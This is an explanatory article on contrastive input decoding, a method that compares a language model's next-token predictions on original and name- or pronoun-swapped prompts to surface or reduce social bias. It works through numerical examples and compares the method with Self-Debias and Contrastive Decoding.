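# Contrastive input decoding: finding and reducing language-model bias by comparing predictions on original and perturbed inputs

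## Background: how a model chooses words and what a swapped-input test asks

Contrastive input decoding (CID) generates text from a language model using two inputs instead of one. The inputs are identical except for one deliberate change, such as a different name or pronoun. CID steers the model towards words that are likely after the first input and unlikely after the second, so the resulting text shows a reader how the change affected the model's predictions. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Surfacing Biases in Large Language Models using Contrastive Input Decoding*, mainly to find social biases that do not appear in a model's ordinary answers. Other methods make the same comparison to reduce bias, by making the predictions for two groups more similar. All of these methods work on the probabilities that a model computes before it produces each word.

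### From scores to words

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The pieces are tokens. In English a token is usually a whole word, sometimes a fragment of one. The model has a fixed vocabulary, of the order of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens according to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, and at each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in that vocabulary. Logits can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

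$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with only four candidate words. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax gives them probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, which is all the model outputs at that step. Picking a word from the distribution is a separate decision, which is why Aboulalaâ advises against the phrase "predict the next best word".

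That decision is called decoding. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, here "all". The program appends "all" and runs the model again on the longer text, where the most probable token is "the", with a probability of 0.77. It repeats this until the answer ends. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so the same model with the same input produces the same text every time. The text tends to be generic and repetitive, and Jurafsky and Martin note that in practice people mostly use sampling instead.

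Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to its probability. "All" comes up 44% of the time and "that" 8% of the time. Plain sampling can go wrong because thousands of improbable tokens might together hold 3% of the probability. Aboulalaâ calculates that a 500-token answer is then almost certain to include at least one of them, and a single odd token can derail the rest because the model predicts every later token from the text so far. Top-k truncation reduces this risk by keeping only the k most probable tokens and rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. With k = 2 in the textbook example, "all" and "the" remain, at about 57% and 43%. Another common setting, temperature, divides every logit by a constant before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises "all" from 44% to 59%, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

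### Bias and counterfactual fairness

Bias here means different treatment tied to a protected attribute, such as sex, race or religion. Models can learn it from the statistics of their training text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that if "he" repeatedly follows "The professor said that" in that text, the model may come to associate professors only with men. Later training does not necessarily undo this. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that standard reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well, improved answers overall but widened the gap in quality between demographic groups.

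The usual formal standard comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. In symbols, take a person whose protected attribute has the value $a$ and whose other observed facts are $c$. Let $F_b(y \mid c, a)$ be the probability that the prediction for this person would have been $y$ if the attribute had been $b$ and the background factors that nobody observes had stayed as they are. Fairness requires, for every outcome $y$ and every alternative value $a'$,

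$$F_{a'}(y \mid c, a) = F_{a}(y \mid c, a)$$

The subscript gives the hypothetical value of the attribute. The terms after the bar are the same on both sides because both refer to the same actual person.

Their example is car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents, and they also like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, for reasons unrelated to how they drive. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge this group, although its members crash no more often than anyone else. If one of them had belonged to another group, the car would have been less likely to be red and the premium would have been lower, so the price fails the test. Hiding race from the insurer does not help, because race was never an input. In a linear version of the example, the insurer reaches a fair price by using both race and colour, because it can work out from the two together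 how aggressive the driver is.

A swapped-input audit applies a simplified form of this idea to language models. The tester writes an original input, $x$, and a perturbed input, $x'$, that differs only in a group marker, and compares what the model does with each. In the insurance example, changing a driver's race also changes everything that race influences, including the colour of the car. A tester who changes "her" to "his" changes only that word, and none of the other details that being a woman or a man would influence. The audit therefore measures only the model's reaction to the marker. It can fail to measure even that, because models also infer protected attributes from indirect cues such as names and hobbies, as Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) observe in *Position*. For example, a prompt that mentions a women's college still suggests a woman after the pronoun has changed.

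### Why open text is hard to compare

A model is easy to audit when it has to choose from a short list of answers. A tester asks the model whether to approve a loan, changes the applicant's sex, and checks whether the answer changes from "yes" to "no". Most fairness benchmarks work roughly this way. According to Demir and colleagues, such tests cannot detect differences that appear only in free text, which is what most people use these models to produce.

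Free-text answers are hard to compare because they have no label to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible strings of twenty tokens. Two answers can also give the same advice in different words, or sound alike but rest on different assumptions. One way to simplify the problem is to compare only the greedy outputs. Yona and colleagues gave Google's T5 model an unfinished sentence about an aspiring doctor who failed "her" or "his" final interview for a hospital residency. Greedy decoding produced the same explanation in both cases, that the candidate was too nervous.

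We can conclude little from that match, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the prompt reads "The doctor failed her interview after being too", the perturbed version replaces "her" with "his", and the model gives nonzero probability to only three next words. We call the next-token distribution $p$ after the original input and $p'$ after the perturbed input.

| Next token | After "her" ($p$) | After "his" ($p'$) |
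|---|---|---|
| nervous | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| emotional | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| tired | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Greedy decoding picks "nervous" both times, so an audit of greedy outputs finds no difference, even though "emotional" is three times as likely for the woman. Most deployed systems sample, so their users would encounter that difference. Greedy decoding can also overstate bias. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) found that it produced disproportionately high bias ratios in its experiments.

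Sampling lets lower-ranked words appear, but it also makes the results depend on chance. If the tester draws five answers to each version of the prompt, then in about one test in three "emotional" will turn up no more often after "her" than after "his", and the tester will miss a threefold difference in probability. Seeing a difference where there is no bias is even more common. If "emotional" has the same 0.30 probability in both versions, the two counts from five answers each will still differ nearly three times out of four.

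Larger samples and proper statistics make the comparison more reliable. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a procedure that samples outputs before and after a change to the input and represents each as a vector of numbers that captures its meaning. It then computes how far the whole set of answers has moved and whether the shift exceeds chance. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) more simply counts a "fairness bug" whenever two responses differ in meaning by more than a set threshold. Both methods produce a number, but someone still has to read the answers to find out how they differ, and a rare but objectionable continuation may not appear until hundreds of answers have been sampled.

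The result also depends on settings unrelated to the people in the prompt. *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (2022) found that bias scores varied so widely with the decoding method and its settings that comparing studies with different set-ups could be misleading. The kind of text requested matters too. Vladimirova and colleagues tested one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on Christian and Muslim men and women. The rate of stereotyped keywords exceeded a 5% alarm threshold for every group when the model continued a story, but for no group when it wrote a personnel memo. Two audits that each used only one of these formats could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

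### When the right answers differ

Even a perfect swapped-input test would show only that a model's answers differ, not whether the difference is wrong. Yona and colleagues take a common medical search, what happens if listeria goes untreated, and add "in men" or "in women". Listeria is a foodborne bacterium, and in pregnancy even an infection that feels mild to the mother can cause miscarriage, stillbirth or a dangerous infection in the newborn. A good answer about women would mention this risk, so giving men and women identical answers would be worse medical advice. But if the model urged men to see a doctor promptly and suggested that women rest, nothing about the disease would justify the difference.

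The pregnancy warning would fail a strict test of counterfactual fairness, since the output changes with the patient's sex. The definition suits decisions such as prices and loans better than it suits information. Demir and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling each of their roughly 2,500 pairs of prompts according to whether the demographic detail affects what a correct answer must contain, and they ask for matching behaviour only where it does not. Much of the field does not make this distinction. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and classed 32 of them as "difference unaware", meaning that they treat any difference between groups as a fault. A model that ignored group membership altogether would do well on those benchmarks, but it would get some facts wrong, such as that the compulsory draft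 in the United States applies only to men.

Drawing the line takes knowledge of the subject as well as a view about fairness. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness* (2026) excludes the factual half of the benchmark by Wang and colleagues from its tests because a model that misses a real difference between groups may simply lack the relevant fact. Similarly, a model that gives men and women the same answer to the listeria question might be even-handed, or it might contain too little information about listeria in pregnancy.

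### Exposing a difference and reducing it

Both uses of the comparison start by subtracting one column of the table above from the other. An auditor who wants to expose the difference looks for the token that gains the most probability when the pronoun changes. "Emotional" is 0.20 more probable after "her", so the auditor's decoding rule raises its probability further, until it overtakes "nervous" and appears in the text. A developer who wants to reduce the difference instead moves the two probabilities of "emotional" closer together, perhaps to 0.20 after either pronoun.

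The first procedure is designed to produce exaggerated text. This text indicates which way the model's predictions lean, but doesn't show how often an ordinary user would see such a sentence. The second procedure aims to change what users see, and developers can apply it during generation or training. Demir and colleagues tried a training penalty that grows with the distance between the two next-token distributions. This also penalizes harmless differences, such as "she" in one answer and "he" in the other, and they mostly compare answers by quality scores instead.

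Mistakes about which differences are legitimate do more harm when the aim is to reduce differences rather than find them. An auditor who contrasts "in women" with "in men" may get a sentence about miscarriage, recognise it as sound medicine and move on. A method that equalises the two predictions weakens the warning for women or inserts it into the answer for men, and no one reviews the result before the patient reads it. Plain instructions to be fair already cause a similar problem. In late 2024, Wang and colleagues added four such instructions to the prompts of three large models, and in nearly every case the models became worse at recognising legitimate differences. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was.

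## The contrastive input decoding rule, step by step

CID changes how a program picks each token from the model's predictions, but not the model itself. Before each pick, the program adjusts every token's probability according to how much that probability differs between the two inputs. A single number, the contrast strength λ, controls the size of this adjustment.

### One step of the algorithm

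Yona and colleagues define the rule for any language model that writes one token at a time. The tester supplies the original input $x$, the perturbed input $x'$ and a value of λ. The inputs can differ in length, since one name may take up more tokens than another, but the same model must process both. The program then repeats these steps until the text is complete:

1. Run the model on $x$ followed by the text generated so far, which gives the distribution $p$. Run it on $x'$ followed by the same text, which gives $p'$.
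2. For every token $w$, compute the difference $\Delta(w) = p(w) - p'(w)$.
3. Multiply $p(w)$ by $e^{\lambda\Delta(w)}$.
4. Divide all the results by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. Pick a token from this new distribution and append it to both inputs.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula for the new distribution:

$$\tilde{p}(w) = \frac{p(w)\,e^{\lambda\Delta(w)}}{\sum_{u} p(u)\,e^{\lambda\Delta(u)}}$$

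A token that is equally likely after both inputs has a difference of zero, so its multiplier is one. At λ = 50, the rule multiplies a token's probability by 1.65 if the token is one percentage point more likely after the original input, and divides it by 1.65 if the token is one point less likely. Setting λ to zero makes every multiplier one, which results in ordinary decoding.

The rule can also be applied to the logits. Softmax exponentiates each logit, so adding $\lambda\Delta(w)$ to a logit has the same effect as multiplying the probability by $e^{\lambda\Delta(w)}$. A programmer can therefore add CID to existing generation code with one line before the softmax. Yona and colleagues adapted the formula from Self-Debias, an earlier method that makes text less toxic by contrasting a prompt with a version written to provoke toxicity.

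Step 5 does not specify how to pick the token. Yona and colleagues use greedy decoding throughout, which makes step 4 unnecessary because dividing all the scores by the same number does not change their order.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester asks a model to complete "In one word, the reason Ahmed failed his job interview:". The perturbed input replaces "Ahmed" with "John". The numbers in this example are invented.

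| Next token | After "Ahmed" ($p$) | After "John" ($p'$) | Difference ($\Delta$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nervous | 0.40 | 0.42 | −0.02 |
| late | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| accent | 0.05 | 0.01 | +0.04 |
| all others together | 0.25 | 0.27 | −0.02 |

Many tokens share the last row, each with a tiny probability. Ordinary greedy decoding outputs "nervous" for both men, but the model is five times as likely to give an accent as the reason when the candidate is called Ahmed.

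Multiplying each probability by $e^{\lambda\Delta(w)}$ gives the following scores, before the division in step 4:

| λ | nervous | late | accent | Greedy CID picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.050 | nervous |
| 10 | 0.327 | 0.300 | 0.075 | nervous |
| 20 | 0.268 | 0.300 | 0.111 | late |
| 40 | 0.180 | 0.300 | 0.248 | late |
| 50 | 0.147 | 0.300 | 0.369 | accent |

The score of "nervous" shrinks as λ grows, the score of "accent" rises, and "late" stays where it is. To find the exact strength at which one token overtakes another, set their scores equal and take logarithms. Token $a$ overtakes token $b$ at

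$$\lambda = \frac{\ln\left(p(b)/p(a)\right)}{\Delta(a)-\Delta(b)}$$

provided that $a$ has the larger difference. "Late" overtakes "nervous" at ln(0.40/0.30)/0.02, or about 14.4. "Accent" overtakes "late" at ln(0.30/0.05)/0.04, or about 44.8. Greedy CID therefore answers "nervous" at strengths up to 14.4, "late" from there to 44.8, and "accent" above that.

CID is supposed to expose a difference, but at λ = 20 it produces "late", which is exactly as likely for John as for Ahmed. It chooses "late" because the score of the only serious alternative has dropped. A reader who saw only the output might conclude that the model stereotypes Ahmed as unpunctual, but nothing in the predictions supports that.

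A middle stage of this kind does not always occur. Without "late", the output would change directly from "nervous" to "accent" at a λ of about 34.7, where both have a score of 0.20. "Late" appears because its score of 0.30 is higher than that. If its original probability were below 0.20, it would never appear. A tester can guard against the misreading by printing $p$ and $p'$, which the program has already computed, beside each chosen word.

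Sampling from the modified distribution instead of taking the top token makes the change more gradual. At λ = 50, after the division in step 4, "accent" comes up about 35% of the time, "late" 28% and "nervous" 14%. The tester would again need many answers to see the pattern, which is one reason to prefer greedy decoding here.

### How the contrast strength shapes the result

As λ rises, the selected token changes in a fixed order, and each new one has a larger difference than the one before it. At very high λ, the program always picks the token with the largest difference, however improbable it was to begin with. In the example, this token is "accent".

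The λ at which these changes happen depends on the prompt and the model. In the earlier example of the doctor who failed her interview, "emotional" was 0.20 more probable after "her", and by the same formula it overtakes "nervous" at a λ of only about 2.6. A λ of 10 would expose the stereotype about the doctor but miss the one about Ahmed. Using the same λ for every prompt keeps the procedure uniform, but it does not make the results for different prompts directly comparable. The same caution applies to comparing two models at one λ.

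Real output varies with λ too. Yona and colleagues ran the prompt about the aspiring doctor on T5 and on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, at strengths of 5 and 50. For the woman, T5's explanation was "she had a bad interview" at λ = 5 and "she wore the wrong outfit to her interview" at λ = 50. An auditor who tried only λ = 5 would have seen a harmless tautology and missed the remark about her clothes. GPT-2's explanation for the woman was "too fat" both in ordinary decoding and at λ = 5, but at λ = 50 it was that she lacked the correct documentation. "Too fat" was also the ordinary answer for the man, so the stronger contrast replaced an offensive explanation given for both sexes with a bland one that distinguished the woman from the man.

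No value of λ is correct in general, and readers cannot check an auditor's choice if the report gives the output at only one value. Reporting the output at several values is better. For the first token, the two distributions do not depend on λ, so one pair of model runs is enough to compute every crossover value and list each word that any λ could produce. Later tokens require new runs wherever different values of λ have produced different text.

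Yona and colleagues also use λ to measure how strongly a change of input affects the output. They look for the smallest λ at which the texts produced for the two inputs differ sufficiently in meaning, and treat a low value as a sign of a strong effect. In the example with Ahmed and John, that value would be about 14.4, where the output changes from "nervous" to "late". The measurement would then show a difference between the men based on a word that does not distinguish them.

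### Reversing the two inputs

The tester also has to decide which input counts as the original. CID($x$; $x'$) starts from the probabilities after "Ahmed" and favours tokens that are more likely after "Ahmed" than after "John". CID($x'$; $x$) starts from the probabilities after "John", and the sign of every difference flips. "Nervous" now starts with the highest probability, 0.42, and has a difference of +0.02, so its lead grows with λ and the reversed run outputs it at every strength. At λ = 50, its score is 1.14, against 0.30 for "late" and 0.001 for "accent".

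An auditor who ran only the reversed version would see no change from the ordinary output and might stop there. The two directions give different results because CID can bring a word to the top only if it is already reasonably probable after the starting input. "Accent" is probable enough for Ahmed, but for John its probability starts at 0.01 and the contrast lowers it further.

GPT-2's answers about the doctor show the same asymmetry. At λ = 5, its explanation for the man changed from his weight to his inability to afford a fee, while its explanation for the woman stayed the same. Yona and colleagues therefore generate text in both directions for every pair of inputs. The two texts are exaggerated in opposite directions, so they differ more than ordinary answers would.

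### From one word to a whole sentence

Most explanations take more than one word, so in step 5 the program appends each chosen token to both inputs before the model predicts the next one. After three steps, the model might be processing "Ahmed failed his interview because he had an" in one run and "John failed his interview because he had an" in the other, even if it would have continued the John sentence differently without the comparison.

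Both runs share the text generated so far, so the name is the only thing that differs between them at every step. If each input generated its own answer, the answer for Ahmed might begin "he had an" and the answer for John "he was too". The next-token distributions would then differ mainly because "an" and "too" are followed by different kinds of word. The probability of a noun such as "accent" would differ greatly between the runs because of grammar alone, which would hide the effect of the name.

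CID appends the same generated text to both inputs, which can create a mismatch when the perturbation affects grammar. In the doctor prompt, the original input says that the doctor failed "her" interview "because", and the natural next word is "she". CID selects "she" and appends it to both versions, so the perturbed one now reads "failed his final residency placement interview at a big hospital because she". It is unclear who "she" refers to in that sentence, and the model's later predictions may partly reflect this. In a second set of prompts, about a software developer, Yona and colleagues end each input with "because he" or "because she". This prevents the mismatch at the first generated word, although a later "her" can bring it back.

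CID also chooses one token at a time without looking ahead, so an early choice can keep it from reaching a large difference later in the answer. Suppose the answer can begin with "was" or "had". "Was" has a probability of 0.70 for Ahmed and 0.72 for John, and "had" has a probability of 0.30 for Ahmed and 0.28 for John. After "had an", the word "accent" has a probability of 0.50 for Ahmed and 0.05 for John. CID reaches this difference only if it first picks "had", which requires a λ above about 21 by the crossover formula. At λ = 20, the answer begins with "was" and the accent is never mentioned.

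The text already written can also weaken the contrast. After "he had an accent that made him look like an", the preceding words may determine the next one so firmly that the name no longer matters. The two distributions then almost coincide, the multipliers are close to one, and the sentence ends much as it would under ordinary greedy decoding. In a long contrastive text, a few words may come from the contrast and the rest from the model's usual predictions. Printing the difference for each token would show which words came from the contrast.

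### Why rare words stay hidden

CID subtracts one probability from the other. It would be just as easy to subtract their logarithms, which amounts to comparing the probabilities by their ratio, and several related methods do so. The choice has a large effect on which words can appear. Here are three tokens at λ = 50:

| After $x$ | After $x'$ | Ratio | Difference | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
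| 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.10 | 148 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.04 | 7.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 0.00099 | 1.05 |

CID multiplies the score of the token in the top row by 148, though that token is only a fifth more likely after the original input than after the perturbed one. It raises the score of the token in the bottom row by only about 5%, despite that token being a hundred times as likely after the original input. This happens because the multiplier depends on the difference between the two probabilities, which can never exceed the token's probability after the original input. A token with $p$ = 0.001 cannot have a difference greater than 0.001, even if it is impossible after the perturbed input, so its multiplier at λ = 50 is never more than about 1.05.

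Raising λ does not solve the problem. In the interview example, λ would have to reach about 5,800 for the rare token to overtake "late", and "accent", with its difference of 0.04, would have passed both long before then. A rare token can rank first only if no other token has a larger difference, so the two distributions would have to be almost identical everywhere else.

This behaviour is defensible because ratios between tiny probabilities are unreliable. A token that falls from one in a million to one in a billion has an enormous ratio but may be only an odd fragment. Subtracting probabilities keeps such tokens out and favours differences that users would often see. But rare output still reaches people when a model has many users. If the rare token in the table is a slur, an auditor using CID would not see it for either group. Yet if a service answers a million such prompts about each group,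 the slur will appear in about 1,000 answers about one group and about ten about the other.

Yona and colleagues warn that a lack of biased continuations does not prove that a model is fair. One reason, which follows from the arithmetic, is that CID can find a moderate stereotype that ranks just below the top answer but is not suited to finding a severe one that appears once in a thousand answers.

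They also keep only the 50 most probable tokens before applying the rule. In the interview example, a token ranked below fiftieth has a probability of at most 0.0052, because at least 48 tokens would have to share the remaining 0.25. Its score at λ = 50 could not exceed 0.007, against 0.369 for "accent", so greedy CID would not select it even without the cut. The cut matters more when sampling, because the many tokens in the tail could together hold a noticeable share of the probability.

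Yona and colleagues do not specify whether they also apply the cut to the distribution after the perturbed input, which could affect attempts to reproduce their results. If they do, a token that ranks fortieth after "Ahmed" and sixtieth after "John" has its probability after "John" set to zero, which makes the difference between its two probabilities slightly too large. Rescaling the surviving probabilities to add up to one also enlarges them, which has roughly the effect of a somewhat higher λ.

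### What the method needs from a model

CID runs the model twice for every token, so a contrastive text takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one of the same length. The two runs are independent, so a program can do both at once. The number of texts increases the computation more. Comparing two groups of ten names takes 100 pairs, and generating in both directions at two strengths gives 400 texts. If each text is ten tokens long, the model runs 8,000 times, compared with 200 times for ordinary greedy answers for the same twenty names. Even 8,000 runs is a small job for models with fewer than a billion parameters, such as those in the original experiments.

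Access is a bigger obstacle, because at every step the program needs the probability of each candidate token after both inputs, and a chat window shows only the finished text. Companies that rent out models through a programming interface have sometimes supplied log probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, which a program can easily convert back. When Google added them to its Vertex AI cloud service, Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, presented them as a way to see the scores of the chosen token and its top alternatives.

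Such lists are short. According to its documentation, the reseller AI/ML API returns at most 20 tokens per position for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whereas Yona and colleagues used 50. Because CID hardly changes the scores of rare tokens, 20 would often be enough for the greedy version. In the interview example, no token outside the top 20 could score above about 0.03 at λ = 50. If a token is on the list for only one input, its probability for the other input must be lower than the last one listed there, so the difference is only slightly uncertain.

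Most of the leading commercial models no longer offer even the short list. The position in December 2026 is as follows:

| Models | Log probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | not supported |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | not supported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | only with reasoning switched off |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | request ignored, field always empty |
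| Gemini 3.x | no longer returned |

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, developers must leave both log-probability settings out of their requests. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the same restriction for GPT-6 Astra from its release on September 3. For the rest of the GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the settings unless "reasoning effort", which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, is "none". Only Terra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna allow that value.

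The entry for Claude comes from Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Anthropic's models. Google withdrew logprobs support that people were already using. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users reported that previously working requests had begun to fail. In another thread there, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether the missing support was a bug and was told it was intended.

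Reasoning partly explains why some OpenAI models don't return log probabilities. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's forum, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Reasoning also complicates CID. A reasoning model writes out long working before its answer, so the reasoning in the two runs may be quite different by the time the answer begins. To keep the runs comparable, a tester would have to treat the working as part of the shared text and apply the contrast from its first token, which requires access to both the working and the probabilities.

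A tester could try to estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times. In the interview example, measuring the difference of 0.04 for "accent" with a standard error of 0.01 takes nearly 600 answers for each name. Even then, the multiplier at λ = 50 could plausibly lie anywhere between 4.5 and 12. This sampling covers only one token, and for the next one the model must continue a partial answer that the tester supplies. Google instructs developers to remove such prefilled answers from Gemini 4 requests. The tester could instead quote the partial answer in the question and ask the model to continue it, but that changes the prompt and may change the predictions.

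Outside testers are left with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They can read every logit directly, although some serving software may not return them all. TGI, Hugging Face's program for running such models as a service, normally returns only the top few tokens at each step and not the full set of logits, as a user learned in *Add scores output from TGI*. Testers can avoid this limit by calling the model from their own code. Companies that run closed models can compute both distributions internally, but an outside auditor could apply CID to those models only if the company granted the same access.

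## How the rule compares with other decoding-time contrasts

CID is one of several decoding methods that adjust a model's next-token distribution by comparing it with a second distribution. The second distribution can come from a different prompt, a different model, or the same prompt with some of its context removed. Most of these methods are meant to improve the text, for example by making it less toxic or repetitive, whereas CID uses the comparison to learn about the model. CID and the method it came from use the difference between probabilities, while nearly all the others use the ratio.

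### Self-Debias: a prompt and a harmful version of it

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, wanted to make a model produce less toxic and biased text without retraining it or banning a list of words. They first tested whether models could recognise such text. They showed each model a passage, asked whether it contained, for example, a threat, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Averaged over six kinds of harmful content, the largest T5 model agreed with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, 87.3% of the time, while the smallest GPT-2 model did no better than chance. So large models already contained information about toxicity that a decoding rule could use.

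Self-Debias extracts this information with a second prompt that invites the harmful content. The program runs the model on the ordinary prompt and on a version that begins with, for example, "The following text contains a threat:". Any word that becomes more likely after the invitation is suspect. If $p$ is the distribution after the ordinary prompt and $p'$ the distribution after the invitation, the difference $\Delta(w) = p(w) - p'(w)$ is negative for a suspect word. The program multiplies each probability $p(w)$ by

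$$\alpha(\Delta(w)) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta(w) \ge 0 \\ e^{\lambda \Delta(w)} & \text{if } \Delta(w) < 0 \end{cases}$$

and rescales the results to add up to one. Here λ is the decay constant of Self-Debias, which sets how fast the penalty grows.

Suppose an insult has a probability of 0.10 after the ordinary prompt and 0.30 after the invitation. With a decay constant of 10, the multiplier is $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, and the insult's score drops to 0.0135. With a decay constant of 50, the multiplier would be almost zero, but Schick and colleagues set a minimum of 0.01. Without it, the computer rounded some multipliers to zero, which made their measure of text quality infinite. A word that the invitation makes less likely, or doesn't affect, keeps its score. To suppress six kinds of content at once, the method uses six invitations and penalises each word according to whichever invitation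 raises its probability most. This takes seven runs of the model for every token.

Schick and colleagues give three reasons for using Self-Debias instead of simply asking the model for text that is not racist. Language models of the time often misunderstood negation. Self-Debias also uses a separate prompt to invite each kind of unwanted content, which makes it easy to suppress several kinds at once. Most importantly, a passage introduced as "not racist" probably has something to do with race, so the instruction would change the probability of every word. Self-Debias keeps the relative probabilities of all words that its prompts don't make more likely.

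In the main test, GPT-2 XL generated a 20-token continuation for each of 1,225 prompts known to push many models towards toxic text. The table gives the share of continuations that Perspective API flagged, averaged over the six kinds of content. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts Wikipedia text, so lower is better.

| Decay constant | Flagged continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
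| no Self-Debias | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| 10 | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| 50 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| 100 | 17.6% | 21.4 |

Banning a list of 403 words did about as well as the weakest setting, at 27.2%, and adding Self-Debias to the list lowered the figure to 22.2%. Human raters read continuations of 100 of the prompts, generated with a decay constant of 100. They found harmful content much less often than the classifier did, but agreed that Self-Debias roughly halved it, from 25.2% to 12.7%. They also rated the Self-Debias continuations as slightly more fluent, despite their worse perplexity.

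The gains on stereotypes were smaller. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and measures how often a model gives the more stereotyped sentence the higher score. An unbiased model would do so half the time. At a decay constant of 50, Self-Debias brought RoBERTa, a model from 2019, from 65.5% to 58.8%, and two versions of the older BERT from about 60% to 57%. On pairs about sexual orientation, it made all three models worse. Schick and colleagues suspect that the template is the cause. For example, one pair consists of "You can't trust gay guys at all" and the same sentence about straight guys. Both sentences discriminate against people for their orientation, so a template that invites the model to discriminate does little to separate them.

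These models are far smaller than current ones, and the figures are now mostly of historical interest. What has lasted is the formula.

### What CID changed

CID keeps the difference in probabilities and the exponential from Self-Debias but removes the upper limit on the multiplier, so tokens that are more likely after the original input gain probability rather than just keep it. In the example of Ahmed and John, with the John prompt as the second input, Self-Debias scales down "nervous" and leaves "accent" at 0.05. Its greedy output changes to "late" at a decay constant of about 14.4 and stays there at any larger value. The change of name doesn't affect "late", which keeps its probability of 0.30, and a rule that only penalises tokens cannot lift a lower-ranked word above it. CID can raise "accent", and its greedy output changes to that word at a contrast strength of about 44.8.

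The two methods also use the second prompt differently. In Self-Debias it deliberately provokes the model, and reversing the two prompts would make the model generate toxic text. In CID both inputs are ordinary text a user might type, so Yona and colleagues can run the comparison in both directions. They describe their approach as conceptually different from earlier contrasts because it aims to understand the perturbation, not to improve the output.

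*Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification* applies the same diagnostic idea to models that reason before they answer. The tester gives one model two contrasting reasoning paths and amplifies the difference between the resulting outputs to bring out rare failures that standard benchmarks miss. Reasoning complicates an ordinary CID test, but here the tester changes it on purpose.

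### Contrastive decoding: a large model and a small one

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which gave the family its name, compares two models on the same text. It builds on the observation that large and small language models fail in similar ways, for instance by repeating themselves, but that small ones do so more. A token that gets a much higher probability from the large model than from the small one probably reflects something only the large model has learned, while a token to which both assign the same probability may be one of these shared failures.

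They call the large model the expert and the small one the amateur. In their experiments the expert had up to 13 billion parameters and the amateur about 100 million. Each token's score is the logarithm of its probability under the expert minus the logarithm of its probability under the amateur:

$$s(w) = \log p_E(w) - \log p_A(w) = \log\frac{p_E(w)}{p_A(w)}$$

In one example, the text so far already contains "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", and the expert gives both words a high probability of appearing again. The correct continuation is "1961", but the expert gives it a probability of only 0.1. The amateur also gives the repeated words a high probability, but it gives "1961" a much lower probability than the expert does, so "1961" gets the higher score.

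Used alone, this score works badly because it can rank implausible tokens above correct ones. In the same example, the expert gives the token "NetMessage" a probability of $3 \times 10^{-9}$, and the amateur gives it $8 \times 10^{-14}$. Both probabilities are tiny, but the first is tens of thousands of times the second, so the token scores 10.6, far above "1961". The score can also be too low for a correct token. The vocabulary splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", and after "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99. The difference between the logarithms is then only 0.0006, which is lower than the scores of many bad continuations.

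The plausibility constraint solves both problems. It allows only tokens whose probability under the expert is at least a set fraction of the top token's:

$$p_E(w) \ge 0.1 \times \max_u p_E(u)$$

Li and colleagues used the fraction 0.1 throughout. After "unic", a token would need a probability of at least 0.099. All the alternatives together have only about 0.01, so "orn" is the only candidate left and is chosen whatever its score. "NetMessage" is too improbable to pass any realistic threshold. The constraint leaves few or no alternatives when the expert puts most of its probability on one token, and many when it spreads its probability widely.

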